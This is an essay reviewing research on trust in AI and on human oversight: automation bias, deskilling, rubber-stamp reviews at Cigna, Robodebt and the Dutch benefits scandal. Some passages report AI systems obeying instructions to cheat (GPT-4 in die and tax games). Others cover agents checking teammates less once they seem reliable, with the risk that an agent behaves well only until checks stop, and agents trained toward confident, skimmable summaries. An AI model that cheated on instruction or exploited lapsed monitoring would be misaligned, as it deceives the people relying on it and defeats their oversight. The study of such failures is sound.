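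The kind of failure probably affects trust too. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) describes experiments in which people assumed that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. When AI failed at something easy for a person, people inferred too much about its overall performance. If so, a medical system that gets a patient's age wrong could lose more trust than one that makes a subtle diagnostic error, even if the subtle error does more harm.

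### Giving up on a better forecaster

It may be reasonable to distrust an untried system after a similar one has failed, but distrust is harder to justify when people have seen the system do better than the alternative.

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to use business students' application files to predict how well the students had done. A statistical model did the same task more accurately than people. In the first of five studies, some of the 361 participants watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the right answers, some made predictions themselves, some did both, and some did neither. All of them then chose whether to be paid based on their own estimates or the model's for ten more predictions, earning a dollar for each one that came close.

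In five studies with 2,367 participants, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose confidence in a forecasting model faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Seeing the model make mistakes made participants less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) traced part of this reaction to a belief that algorithms, unlike people, cannot learn from mistakes. Pointing out that an algorithm can learn reduced the avoidance, so a company might limit the loss of trust after a failure by showing users what it has corrected.

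Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them advice of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164), and let them guess again. Everyone got the same advice, but some people thought it came from an algorithm and others thought it came from earlier participants. People moved 45 per cent of the way towards the algorithm's advice and 30 per cent of the way towards other people's. Someone whose first guess was 143 pounds would move to 152 on an algorithm's advice, but only to 149 on other people's.

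The two findings are compatible. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and they were comparing it with other people rather than with themselves. Logg and colleagues point out that in Dietvorst's studies, people who had seen no predictions chose the model more often than the human. People may therefore start out favouring a machine and turn against it once they see it make mistakes. The trust-collapse argument describes the same sequence happening over years, although in these experiments it took minutes and the errors were ones that even a good forecaster ordinarily makes.

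Later reviews find no general rule that people prefer humans or machines. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes an analysis of 163 studies that set out to reconcile the two findings. According to MIT Sloan, the results fit the idea that people judge AI by whether it is more capable than a person at the task and whether the task needs personal treatment. Another review, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. It concluded that this aversion depends strongly on context, changes quickly and often results from how researchers study it. These averages provide little evidence about trust collapse, which concerns what happens after a failure.

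### Whether openness protects trust

Schilke and Reimann found in 2025 that people who admit to using AI are trusted less, even though organisations often promise to be open about AI to keep the public's trust. University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that the result held across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. It made no difference whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The loss of trust was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it did not disappear. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* reports that people also believe news less when they think AI wrote it.

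Schilke and Reimann also found that people lose even more trust if someone else exposes their use of AI than if they disclose it themselves. Disclosure therefore protects trust only when exposure is likely. Suppose a client's trust in a consultant falls by 2 points if the consultant admits using AI, by 3 if someone else exposes it, and not at all if it stays hidden. A consultant who cared only about trust would keep quiet unless the chance of exposure was above two-thirds. Without monitoring, honest consultants do worse than secretive ones, much as reliable suppliers do in Akerlof's market.

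The lower trust may also be justified. The client has reason to care whether AI drafted a report, and O'Neill would not want the client's trust to survive only because the consultant kept quiet. Admitting to the use of AI is different from admitting that an AI system failed or explaining how staff monitor it, so the experiments do not test Knowles and Richards's claim that announcing and punishing failures can raise trust. They do suggest that a long-hidden failure lowers trust more when an outsider reveals it, as the fourth step of the argument assumes. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about AI at work makes people trust you less* leaves open whether the loss of trust from disclosure will shrink as AI becomes common.

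### The liar's dividend

AI can also weaken trust in things that are genuine. Once people know that software can fake a recording, a politician can dismiss a real one as fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians benefit from falsely calling a real scandal misinformation, in five experiments with 15,287 Americans. Participants read or watched a true story about a former politician who had said something offensive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then read a made-up statement in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation, while others read no response. The statement either stressed how hard it is to know what is true nowadays or blamed political opponents.

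Both versions of the false claim worked against written stories, raising support for the politician by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who read a false claim. The claims also won over some supporters of the opposing party. They failed against video in three of four tests.

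Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, did find an effect for video. They showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, real footage of an American politician slurring a speech and told them the politician was allegedly drunk. Participants then read either the politician's false claim that the video was a deepfake or an apology. Those who read the false claim rated the politician more than a point higher for leadership on a seven-point scale. But an apology confirms the accusation, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of lying from the harm of confessing. Schiff and colleagues had compared the lie with silence when they tested video.

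It is unclear how much of the liar's dividend comes from AI. In one experiment, Schiff and colleagues compared the claim of misinformation with a plain denial, which politicians have always been able to use. The claim worked slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance. They acknowledge that liars may gain no more today than they used to.

The false claims also did not change general trust in the media, compared with no response. This counts against the idea that distrust spreads easily, though trust may already have been too low to fall much, since only 23 to 33 per cent of the people who saw no response said they trusted the media. Grohmann and colleagues also found no direct effect on media trust. The more lasting damage may be to accountability, because a parliament or a court cannot judge conduct if the person concerned can persuade people that the evidence is fake.

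### Oversight as a source of trust

If missing oversight causes distrust, adding oversight should restore trust. Longoni and colleagues tested this with 304 people, who read that most of a state's disability benefit decisions were wrong. One group read that an algorithm had made the errors, then rated an algorithm that Ohio might use. A second group read about a person's errors and rated a person. A third group read about the algorithm's errors but rated an Ohio system in which an algorithm made a first calculation and a person made the final decision.

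On the seven-point scale, participants rated the chance of error at 5.39 for the algorithm, 4.60 for the person and 4.30 for the two together. Adding a human reviewer removed the extra suspicion of the algorithm. The difference between the algorithm alone and the algorithm with a reviewer was 0.81 standard deviations, larger than most effects in the paper.

This supports the argument, but participants read about a situation quite different from the oversight of an AI agent. The person in Ohio made every decision with a machine's help, whereas staff who oversee agents mostly watch actions the agents have already taken. Participants also knew nothing about how well the person would check. A reviewer who approved everything in two seconds would presumably have earned the same rating, so mentioning oversight can produce trust whether or not the oversight works. The description of the failed algorithm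 also mentioned no reviewer, so participants could reasonably think it had failed for lack of one. If a reviewer had approved the failed decision, promising another reviewer might not reassure anyone.

The liar's-dividend experiments include a second small test. When Schiff and colleagues followed a politician's false claim with a fact-check rejecting it, the politician's gain in support disappeared, though that gain had been small and only borderline statistically significant. The students Slovic surveyed put great weight on a citizens' board with the power to close a nuclear plant, which also suggests that outside checks matter.

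Researchers have given accountability little attention. Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in AI*, reviewed 329 papers on trust in AI and classed only 5 under accountability, compared with 53 under explainability and transparency. None of the experiments described here varied how long a failure had stayed hidden, or whether anyone faced consequences for it. Researchers could better test the argument by telling all participants about the same failure, but telling some that staff had caught it within a day and others that it had run for a year. Some weeks later, they would measure whether participants still used other systems.

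### Trust between AI agents

AI agents increasingly work in teams and check one another, which is one proposed remedy for overworked human reviewers. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) used a game in which checking costs money to measure how closely an agent checks a teammate that has always been right.

Four agents try to escape from a room by giving a four-part password. Each knows one part, and can pay a coin to look at another agent's puzzle and solve it independently. If an agent volunteers the right password, the survivors escape and keep their remaining coins. A wrong password kills the agent that offers it, and if nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth, D, followed a script that set when it would be wrong.

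Chen counted how often the agents paid to check each other, and treated a fall in checks as trust, without any claim about what goes on inside the models. To allow for models that are simply cautious, Chen compared each one with a version that remembered nothing from earlier games. The average numbers of checks per game were:

| Model | No memory of earlier games | D always right | D wrong in the first game only |
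|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

The four more capable models cut their checks on the whole team by roughly 60 to 85 per cent when teammate D was always right, though some models rarely checked D even without memory. After a single early failure, checking stayed higher over the ten reliable games that followed for most models, but not for Sonnet. Checking still fell as D proved reliable, but more slowly than for a teammate with a clean record. Two failures in a row had a longer effect than two failures further apart. With Sonnet, D received 57 per cent of all checks after failing in games 1 and 2, but only 24 per cent after failing in games 1 and 5.

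Chen reports that after one failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed a larger share of their checks at D, while the two Claude models went back to checking everyone. The shares support this, but multiplying them by the total number of checks gives a different grouping. Checks on teammates other than D rose from about 0.6 to 2.0 per game for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 1.2 to 1.6 for Opus, and stayed the same for Sonnet. Distrust therefore spread to agents that had done nothing wrong in Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus, whereas Chen's account suggests Opus and Sonnet.

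More checking did not make the teams safer. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most but had the lowest survival rate in the games with failures, 44 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for GPT-5.1. Nearly all of its deaths happened because nobody volunteered. That result depends on rules that punish delay, and a hospital or a bank could set up its agents so that waiting was safe. The samples were also small, with five runs per model for the reliable teammate and ten for each pattern of failure, and the puzzles were simple arithmetic.

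The fall in checking matters more to the argument about oversight than the scores do. An organisation that has AI agents monitor one another cannot assume they will keep checking at the same rate, since the capable models checked least when nothing had gone wrong for a while. This may be efficient, since occasional checks were enough to deter cheats in Han and colleagues' game. But D gained nothing from its errors, so Chen's experiment does not show how these models would cope with an agent that behaved well only until the checks stopped.

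### What short experiments leave out

Most of the human participants spent a few minutes on a questionnaire. Longoni and colleagues paid many of their participants 35 cents to imagine needing a benefit, and people who actually need one may apply regardless of what they think of the algorithm. Even after reading about an algorithm's failure, the average participant was more likely than not to apply for disability benefits. Dietvorst and colleagues have better evidence of behaviour, because a bad choice cost their participants money, but participants in the first study could earn at most 10 dollars from the ten predictions.

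The experiments also measured reactions almost immediately, so they cannot show whether distrust lasts. Schiff and colleagues note that their participants read the politician's denial right after reading about the scandal, while in real life the denial might come later and both might fade.

Attitudes to AI may also have changed. Longoni and colleagues published their results online in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, when few people had compared AI products. People who now use several may find it easier to believe that AI systems differ, and that belief removed most of the spillover in the experiments.

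## Studies of whether people supervising AI check its work

In an experiment by Longoni and colleagues, just mentioning a human reviewer made people expect fewer errors from an algorithm. Other researchers have tested, mostly with doctors, whether reviewers actually check an algorithm's work.

### Absent, nominal and working oversight

Oversight is absent when nobody watches a system or could stop it. It is nominal when someone is assigned to oversee the system but doesn't look, can't judge what they see, or has no power to change the outcome. It is working when the overseer catches most of the system's serious mistakes in time to correct them.

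Approval rates are weak evidence of whether people check an AI's work. If a bank's software makes a bad recommendation on one loan in 100, a loan officer who studies every file and catches the errors will approve 99 per cent of the recommendations, and one who signs everything without reading it will approve 100 per cent.

The argument about trust collapse and runaway automation starts with organisations that automate faster than they add monitoring. If much oversight is nominal, with reviewers approving work they haven't properly checked, organisations that did add reviewers have the same problem. But if critics can call oversight nominal after any failure, no failure can count against the argument. The claim that oversight is nominal therefore needs evidence of how well reviewers check AI's work, independent of whether something later went wrong.

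### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. People may follow a wrong instruction or miss a problem because the machine did not report it. *The oversight paradox*, from the World Economic Forum, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made such errors about 55 per cent of the time, even though they could have checked the information that exposed the fault.

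Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and place each in one of the standard categories for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The radiologists chose the right category this often:

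| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that the inexperienced radiologists in the study typically rated the system's accuracy at 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2 out of 10. Radiologists who believe this are being fairly sensible when they defer to the system, but they provide little check on its errors.

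Average accuracy can hide the problem. If the suggestions had been wrong in one of every 100 scans, and the inexperienced radiologists had kept the same two accuracy rates, they would have been right about 79 per cent of the time overall. That is almost the same as their accuracy when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that tracked only the average would not notice anything wrong.

Dratsch and colleagues showed a suggestion with every scan, so they could not compare how the same radiologists performed with and without one. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment that made this comparison. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels), once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan normal in 19 of 30 readings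 without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Experience therefore protected readers fully in this experiment but only partly in the mammogram one, and nine readers are too few to establish how much it usually helps.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, counts an answer as automation bias only if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion, because a doctor can be wrong without having followed the AI.

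Language models may make automation bias worse, because they express wrong answers as fluently as right ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, cites related studies in which people took a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy. In another study it cites, experienced programmers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and often work, but an agent can depart from its plan, and tests cover only what somebody thought to test.

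### Whether reviewers lose the skill to check

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less able they are to take over when it fails. She called this an irony of automation. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply her argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

According to Mitchell and her co-authors, people who use an agent have to pursue their own goals while also judging a long stream of plans, actions and requests for permission. After enough requests, users stop paying attention, which the researchers call approval fatigue. Users also do less of the underlying work, so they gradually lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. Developers may then make the problem worse by treating approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version. If tired users approve confident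 summaries that are easy to skim, the system learns to write more of them. The researchers present this last step as a risk and do not show that it has happened.

The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of four Polish clinics that began using AI to find polyps in late 2021. The clinics switched the AI on or off according to the date, so their doctors kept doing some examinations without it. In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 per cent among patients they examined without AI. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

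The study had no comparison clinics that went without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. For example, Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that this increase in workload might explain the result.

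Two details in the paper give his suggestion some support. First, doctors who had the AI switched on found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which was also below the earlier rate without AI, though that difference could be chance. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would lower detection both with and without AI. Second, the fall was uneven. Five of the 19 doctors account for about two-thirds of the missing detections, and rates fell furthest at the clinics where they had started highest, as one would expect if those starting rates had been high by chance. Against his suggestion, the later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, and the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex.

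Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss of skill in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients in the first phase and 27.2 per cent in the last. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

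Both results may be right. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so they may have become less attentive in a way that wears off once they stop using it. People who supervise AI every day are in a similar position to the Polish doctors. The Norwegian study also left out the smallest polyps, which are presumably the easiest to miss, and its margin of error for experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall to about 23 per cent. Neither study measured whether doctors became worse at noticing the AI's mistakes, which matters most for oversight.

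### Reviews that take about a second

A review can also fail because the employer never meant it to be thorough. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

The system, called PXDX, compares a patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for that diagnosis. It is far simpler than modern AI. Former employees told ProPublica that doctors signed the resulting rejections in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took ten seconds. Automation bias explains little of this, and better training would not have helped, because the doctors never saw the evidence that might have changed their minds.

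Cigna had a financial reason to work this way. Rejecting a claim after a proper review can cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many claims are worth, so Cigna had previously paid those claims. When it considered adding one nerve test to the list, it estimated that it would reject 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million.

Effective oversight came later, if the patient appealed. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed against Cigna's refusal to pay $350 for his vitamin D test. A Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but seven months after the test an independent reviewer read van Terheyden's records and found it justified. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), about 80 per cent of customers' appeals against denials succeeded. If both figures apply to PXDX, appeals reversed about 4 rejections in 100. Almost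 nobody checked the other 96, though not all of them were wrong, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

Cigna called ProPublica's reporting biased and incomplete, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a statement that PBS read on air, it said the process gave medical directors more time for complex cases. That is a reasonable way to divide the work if the cases treated as simple are simple, but van Terheyden's case was not a simple one.

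Ben Green reviewed policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws, which he describes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, which research on how people use algorithms does not support. They also make flawed algorithms look legitimate, because an agency can point to the human reviewer, and this makes it harder to hold the officials who chose the system accountable. Green proposes a two-stage process in which agencies must justify an algorithm before adopting it, instead of relying on a reviewer afterwards.

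Longoni and colleagues' result fits the claim about legitimacy. It is harder to say whether the policies do net harm. Even a weak reviewer catches some errors, as the very experienced radiologists did in nearly half of the cases where the advice was wrong. Requiring a reviewer does harm only if it leads agencies to adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected, or to skip better safeguards. Green's argument makes that plausible, but it is difficult to observe what an agency would have done under a different law.

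### Delegation and dishonesty

Supervisors may have reasons of their own not to look closely. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this with a game in which people see a die roll in private, report the number, and earn one cent for each point they report. They can therefore cheat by reporting a higher number. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported ten rolls themselves or had a machine do it, with one of three ways of instructing the machine. The share who stayed honest depended heavily on the method:

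- 95 per cent when they reported the rolls themselves
- about 75 per cent when they wrote a rule for each of the six possible rolls
- about 50 per cent when they chose example data to train the machine
- about 15 per cent when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit"

The dial let people profit from cheating without asking the machine to cheat. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that between a third and a half of these participants cheated as much as possible. In a second experiment, where people could choose whether to delegate, about half delegated regardless of the method offered. The vaguer methods therefore did not lead more people to delegate, but the people who delegated through them cheated more.

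Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language to a language model or to another person. In the die game, people asked machines to cheat about as often as they asked humans. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, they asked machines to declare 83 per cent of it and humans 85 per cent. Machines and humans differed more in how often they obeyed. When told to cheat fully, GPT-4 complied 93 per cent of the time in the die game and 61 per cent in the tax game. Human agents complied 42 and 26 per cent of the time, although they could earn a bonus for complying.

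The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their compliance rates are weak evidence about current systems. The experiments suggest that employees who refuse bad instructions are a check on their managers, and that a company can lose this check when it replaces them with software. A manager who has set a vague goal and profits from the result also has little incentive to find out how the machine achieved it. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, but that evidence helps oversight only if somebody reads it.

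### How experienced users supervise agents

Records from coding agents might suggest that people are giving up on supervision. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that users approve 93 per cent of agents' permission requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for approval before each action by default, but users can switch this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users did so in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent.

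The same experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is a stretch of work between the user's messages), compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people supervise differently, but not necessarily less, as they gain experience. Users who approve every action have little need to interrupt because they can refuse the next step, but those who let the agent run have to watch it and step in. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, so fewer interventions need not mean worse work.

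This is a fair correction to the idea that automatic approval means no oversight. A person who clicks "yes" to everything provides only nominal oversight, and may well do better by watching the whole task. But the extra interruptions may not reflect closer oversight of automatically approved work. Anthropic reports the rates of automatic approval and interruption as separate averages, so the extra interruptions might come largely from sessions in which users still approved each action. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more help. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. Users supplied missing context or corrections in 32 per cent of them, and another 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

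Anthropic's data on other companies' agents show the opposite pattern. People were involved in 87 per cent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the software that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Complex tasks give an agent more opportunities to make mistakes that no one notices, and they are also harder to supervise step by step, whatever the user intends.

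Anthropic, which sells these agents, uses its findings to argue against laws that would require people to approve every action. Mitchell and her co-authors also think constant approvals wear people out. Unlike Anthropic, they doubt that people who have stopped approving each step can still intervene well, because people do not easily switch from routine, half-attentive work to careful analysis in the middle of a task. Anthropic's interruption rates show that users do step in, but do not measure what share of the agent's serious mistakes users catch.

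AI-written code is also unusually easy to check. Users can run it and see whether it works, while a lawyer checking an AI's legal advice may have to redo most of the research.

### Ways to make people check

Mitchell and her co-authors propose changes for the companies that build agents and for those that use them. Builders could make users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, so that it cannot anchor their judgement. Builders could also let an agent do routine tasks without approval and have it ask only when a decision needs human judgement. An agent could also finish a logical piece of work and present all the changes together, which is easier to assess than a string of separate requests. Cigna's batches were very different, because one click covered 50 unrelated patients.

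Organisations that use agents could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI to keep up their skills. They could stop rewarding reviewers for speed. They could also keep reviewers separate from people who profit when the agent's work is approved, which would address part of the problem Köbis and colleagues found. In an interview with the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggests showing doctors the probability the AI assigns to each output and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions.

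These proposals draw on research in aviation, medicine and psychology, and Mitchell and her co-authors have not tested them together on people who oversee agents. Users may also dislike systems that make them rely on AI less. One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and her co-authors reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. This difference makes adaptation harder but not impossible, and the Norwegian doctors are some evidence that skills can survive a period of AI use.

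Organisations could also monitor reviewers with the measures that Kasneci and Kasneci suggest, including review times and the detection of planted errors. Review times are easy to fake, because a reviewer who knows they are being timed can wait 30 seconds before clicking. Detection of planted errors, which Mitchell and her co-authors also recommend, is harder to fake, but a second check has to remove any planted errors that the reviewer misses. A reviewer who catches 2 of 12 planted errors is providing nominal oversight, even if the agent itself has not yet made a serious mistake.

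## Inquiries into public bodies that relied on automated systems

Official inquiries into three government scandals, in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, found that public bodies had spent years demanding money from people who owed nothing, or far less than the bill. Lawyers, tribunals, staff and the people accused had warned these bodies of the errors, whereas the doctors in the automation-bias experiments often failed to notice that the machine was wrong.

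### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits, ran from 2015 to 2019. A person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight, but employers often reported a single total for the whole year to the tax office. The Department of Human Services compared these reports with the earnings people had declared. If the two did not match and the person gave no satisfactory explanation, software divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights. The department then claimed back any benefit that the averaged income would have ruled out.

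Suppose a woman is out of work for half the year, claims benefit for those 13 fortnights and correctly reports that she earned nothing. She then finds a job that pays 2,000 dollars a fortnight and stops claiming. Her employer reports 26,000 dollars for the year, an average of 1,000 dollars a fortnight over the full year. For simplicity, assume the benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100 in that fortnight.

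| Dollars per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | 0 | 2,000 |
| Averaged earnings | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benefit she received | 500 | 0 |
| Benefit due on the averaged earnings | 50 | 50 |

On the averaged figures, she was overpaid 450 dollars in each of the first 13 fortnights, a debt of 5,850 dollars. A 10 per cent penalty raises the bill to 6,435 dollars, although she owes nothing. On the same figures, she could have received 50 dollars a fortnight in the second half of the year, but she gets no credit for that because she did not claim it.

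Income averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount all year. Professor Peter Whiteford analysed government data and found that almost no benefit recipients with earnings had such steady incomes, according to ANU Reporter's *income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. He pointed out in Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed to errors because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

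The department had long used the same mismatches as a reason to investigate. Each year its staff chose the roughly 20,000 most suspicious files, contacted the people concerned and, where necessary, asked employers for details. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which obtained more than 958,000 documents, found that Robodebt shifted most of this work onto the recipients. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week. It left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. The expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The government forecast that the package containing Robodebt would save 1.7 billion Australian dollars over five years.

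Many people never replied, some because the department wrote to an old address. In 2015 trials, only about 40 per cent contacted the department, so officials could have predicted that they would decide most cases using averages. By late January 2017, the department had used averages to bill 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

The Commission traced a series of warnings:

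| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might conflict with the law | The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no new law was needed |
| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service told the minister that averaging produced wrong debts | Ministers defended the scheme in the media |
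| August 2018 | An outside law firm drafted advice that averaging was not permissible | Officials never had the advice finalised or acted on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averages alone could not prove a debt | The government stopped relying on averages alone in November |

Ministers could have ended the scheme at any of these points, and the Commission concluded that they should have abandoned or drastically revised it at the start of 2017.

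Two outside bodies came close to making the government confront whether the scheme was legal. One was the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated in 2017. The Department of Social Services first gave him a new, favourable legal opinion and left out the one from 2014. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over but falsely told him how the scheme had since changed. The Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information, and ministers used his report for years to answer critics. The case clearly illustrates the danger Green described, that weak oversight can make a bad system look legitimate.

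People could also challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Several of its members ruled that average income could not prove a debt. The department corrected the individual case, did not appeal, and kept using averages for everyone else. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other people with Robodebts could not easily find out about them. Appeals against Cigna's rejections had the same weakness, since a successful appeal helped one patient but did not change the process.

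Two lawsuits in 2019 ended the averaging. The government refunded 746 million dollars to about 381,000 people and cancelled another 1.75 billion in debts. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reported that a judge approved a further 475 million in June 2026 for about 125,000 people, an average of 3,800 dollars each. The total cost has passed 2.4 billion, well above the savings that had made the scheme attractive.

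Individuals have faced fewer consequences. The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's anti-corruption agency, the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The agency's report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled colleagues in another department while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The agency cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, the minister who approved the scheme's development and later became prime minister. The agency did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because a criminal court could not hear the key admissions they had made to the agency.

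### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Software played a smaller part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority paid the benefit to parents in advance, and parents had to show afterwards that they had paid their own share of the costs. Until 2019, officials and courts read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who received 10,000 euros in a year and could not account for 200 euros of her own contribution could have to repay the full 10,000. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros and lost their homes or savings.

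From 2013 the tax authority used a model trained on past applications to predict which new ones were likely to contain mistakes. It gave each application a risk score, and staff examined those with the highest scores. For several years the model took into account whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the Dutch data protection authority later found unlawful and discriminatory. Because it learned from data, the model was closer to modern AI than Robodebt's arithmetic was, but it only selected people for checks. Officials decided whether a parent had broken the rules, and the all-or-nothing reading of those rules made the demands so large. The tax authority also investigated many families because they had used a childminding agency that it suspected of fraud. A fair model would have distributed the investigations differently, but the parents it selected would still have faced ruinous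 demands.

The lower house of the Dutch parliament set up a wider inquiry into thirty years of policy on benefit fraud. Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law", 2024) blamed all three branches of the state, any of which could have stopped the harm years earlier. Parliament had passed bad laws and failed to repair them, and many of its members had pushed for harsher treatment of fraud. The executive had acted unlawfully, and the administrative courts had known about cases of extreme hardship and disregarded them.

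The committee found that the prospect of recovering money distorted decisions here too, leading agencies to look for more fraud even when there was none left to find. It also found that the authorities had come to treat small mistakes as fraud. Like the Australian inquiry, it described warnings from inside and outside government that went unheeded. One came from Sandra Palmen, then a lawyer at the tax authority and now the minister in charge of compensation. She advised in 2017 that the authority had acted unlawfully towards a group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow the advice.

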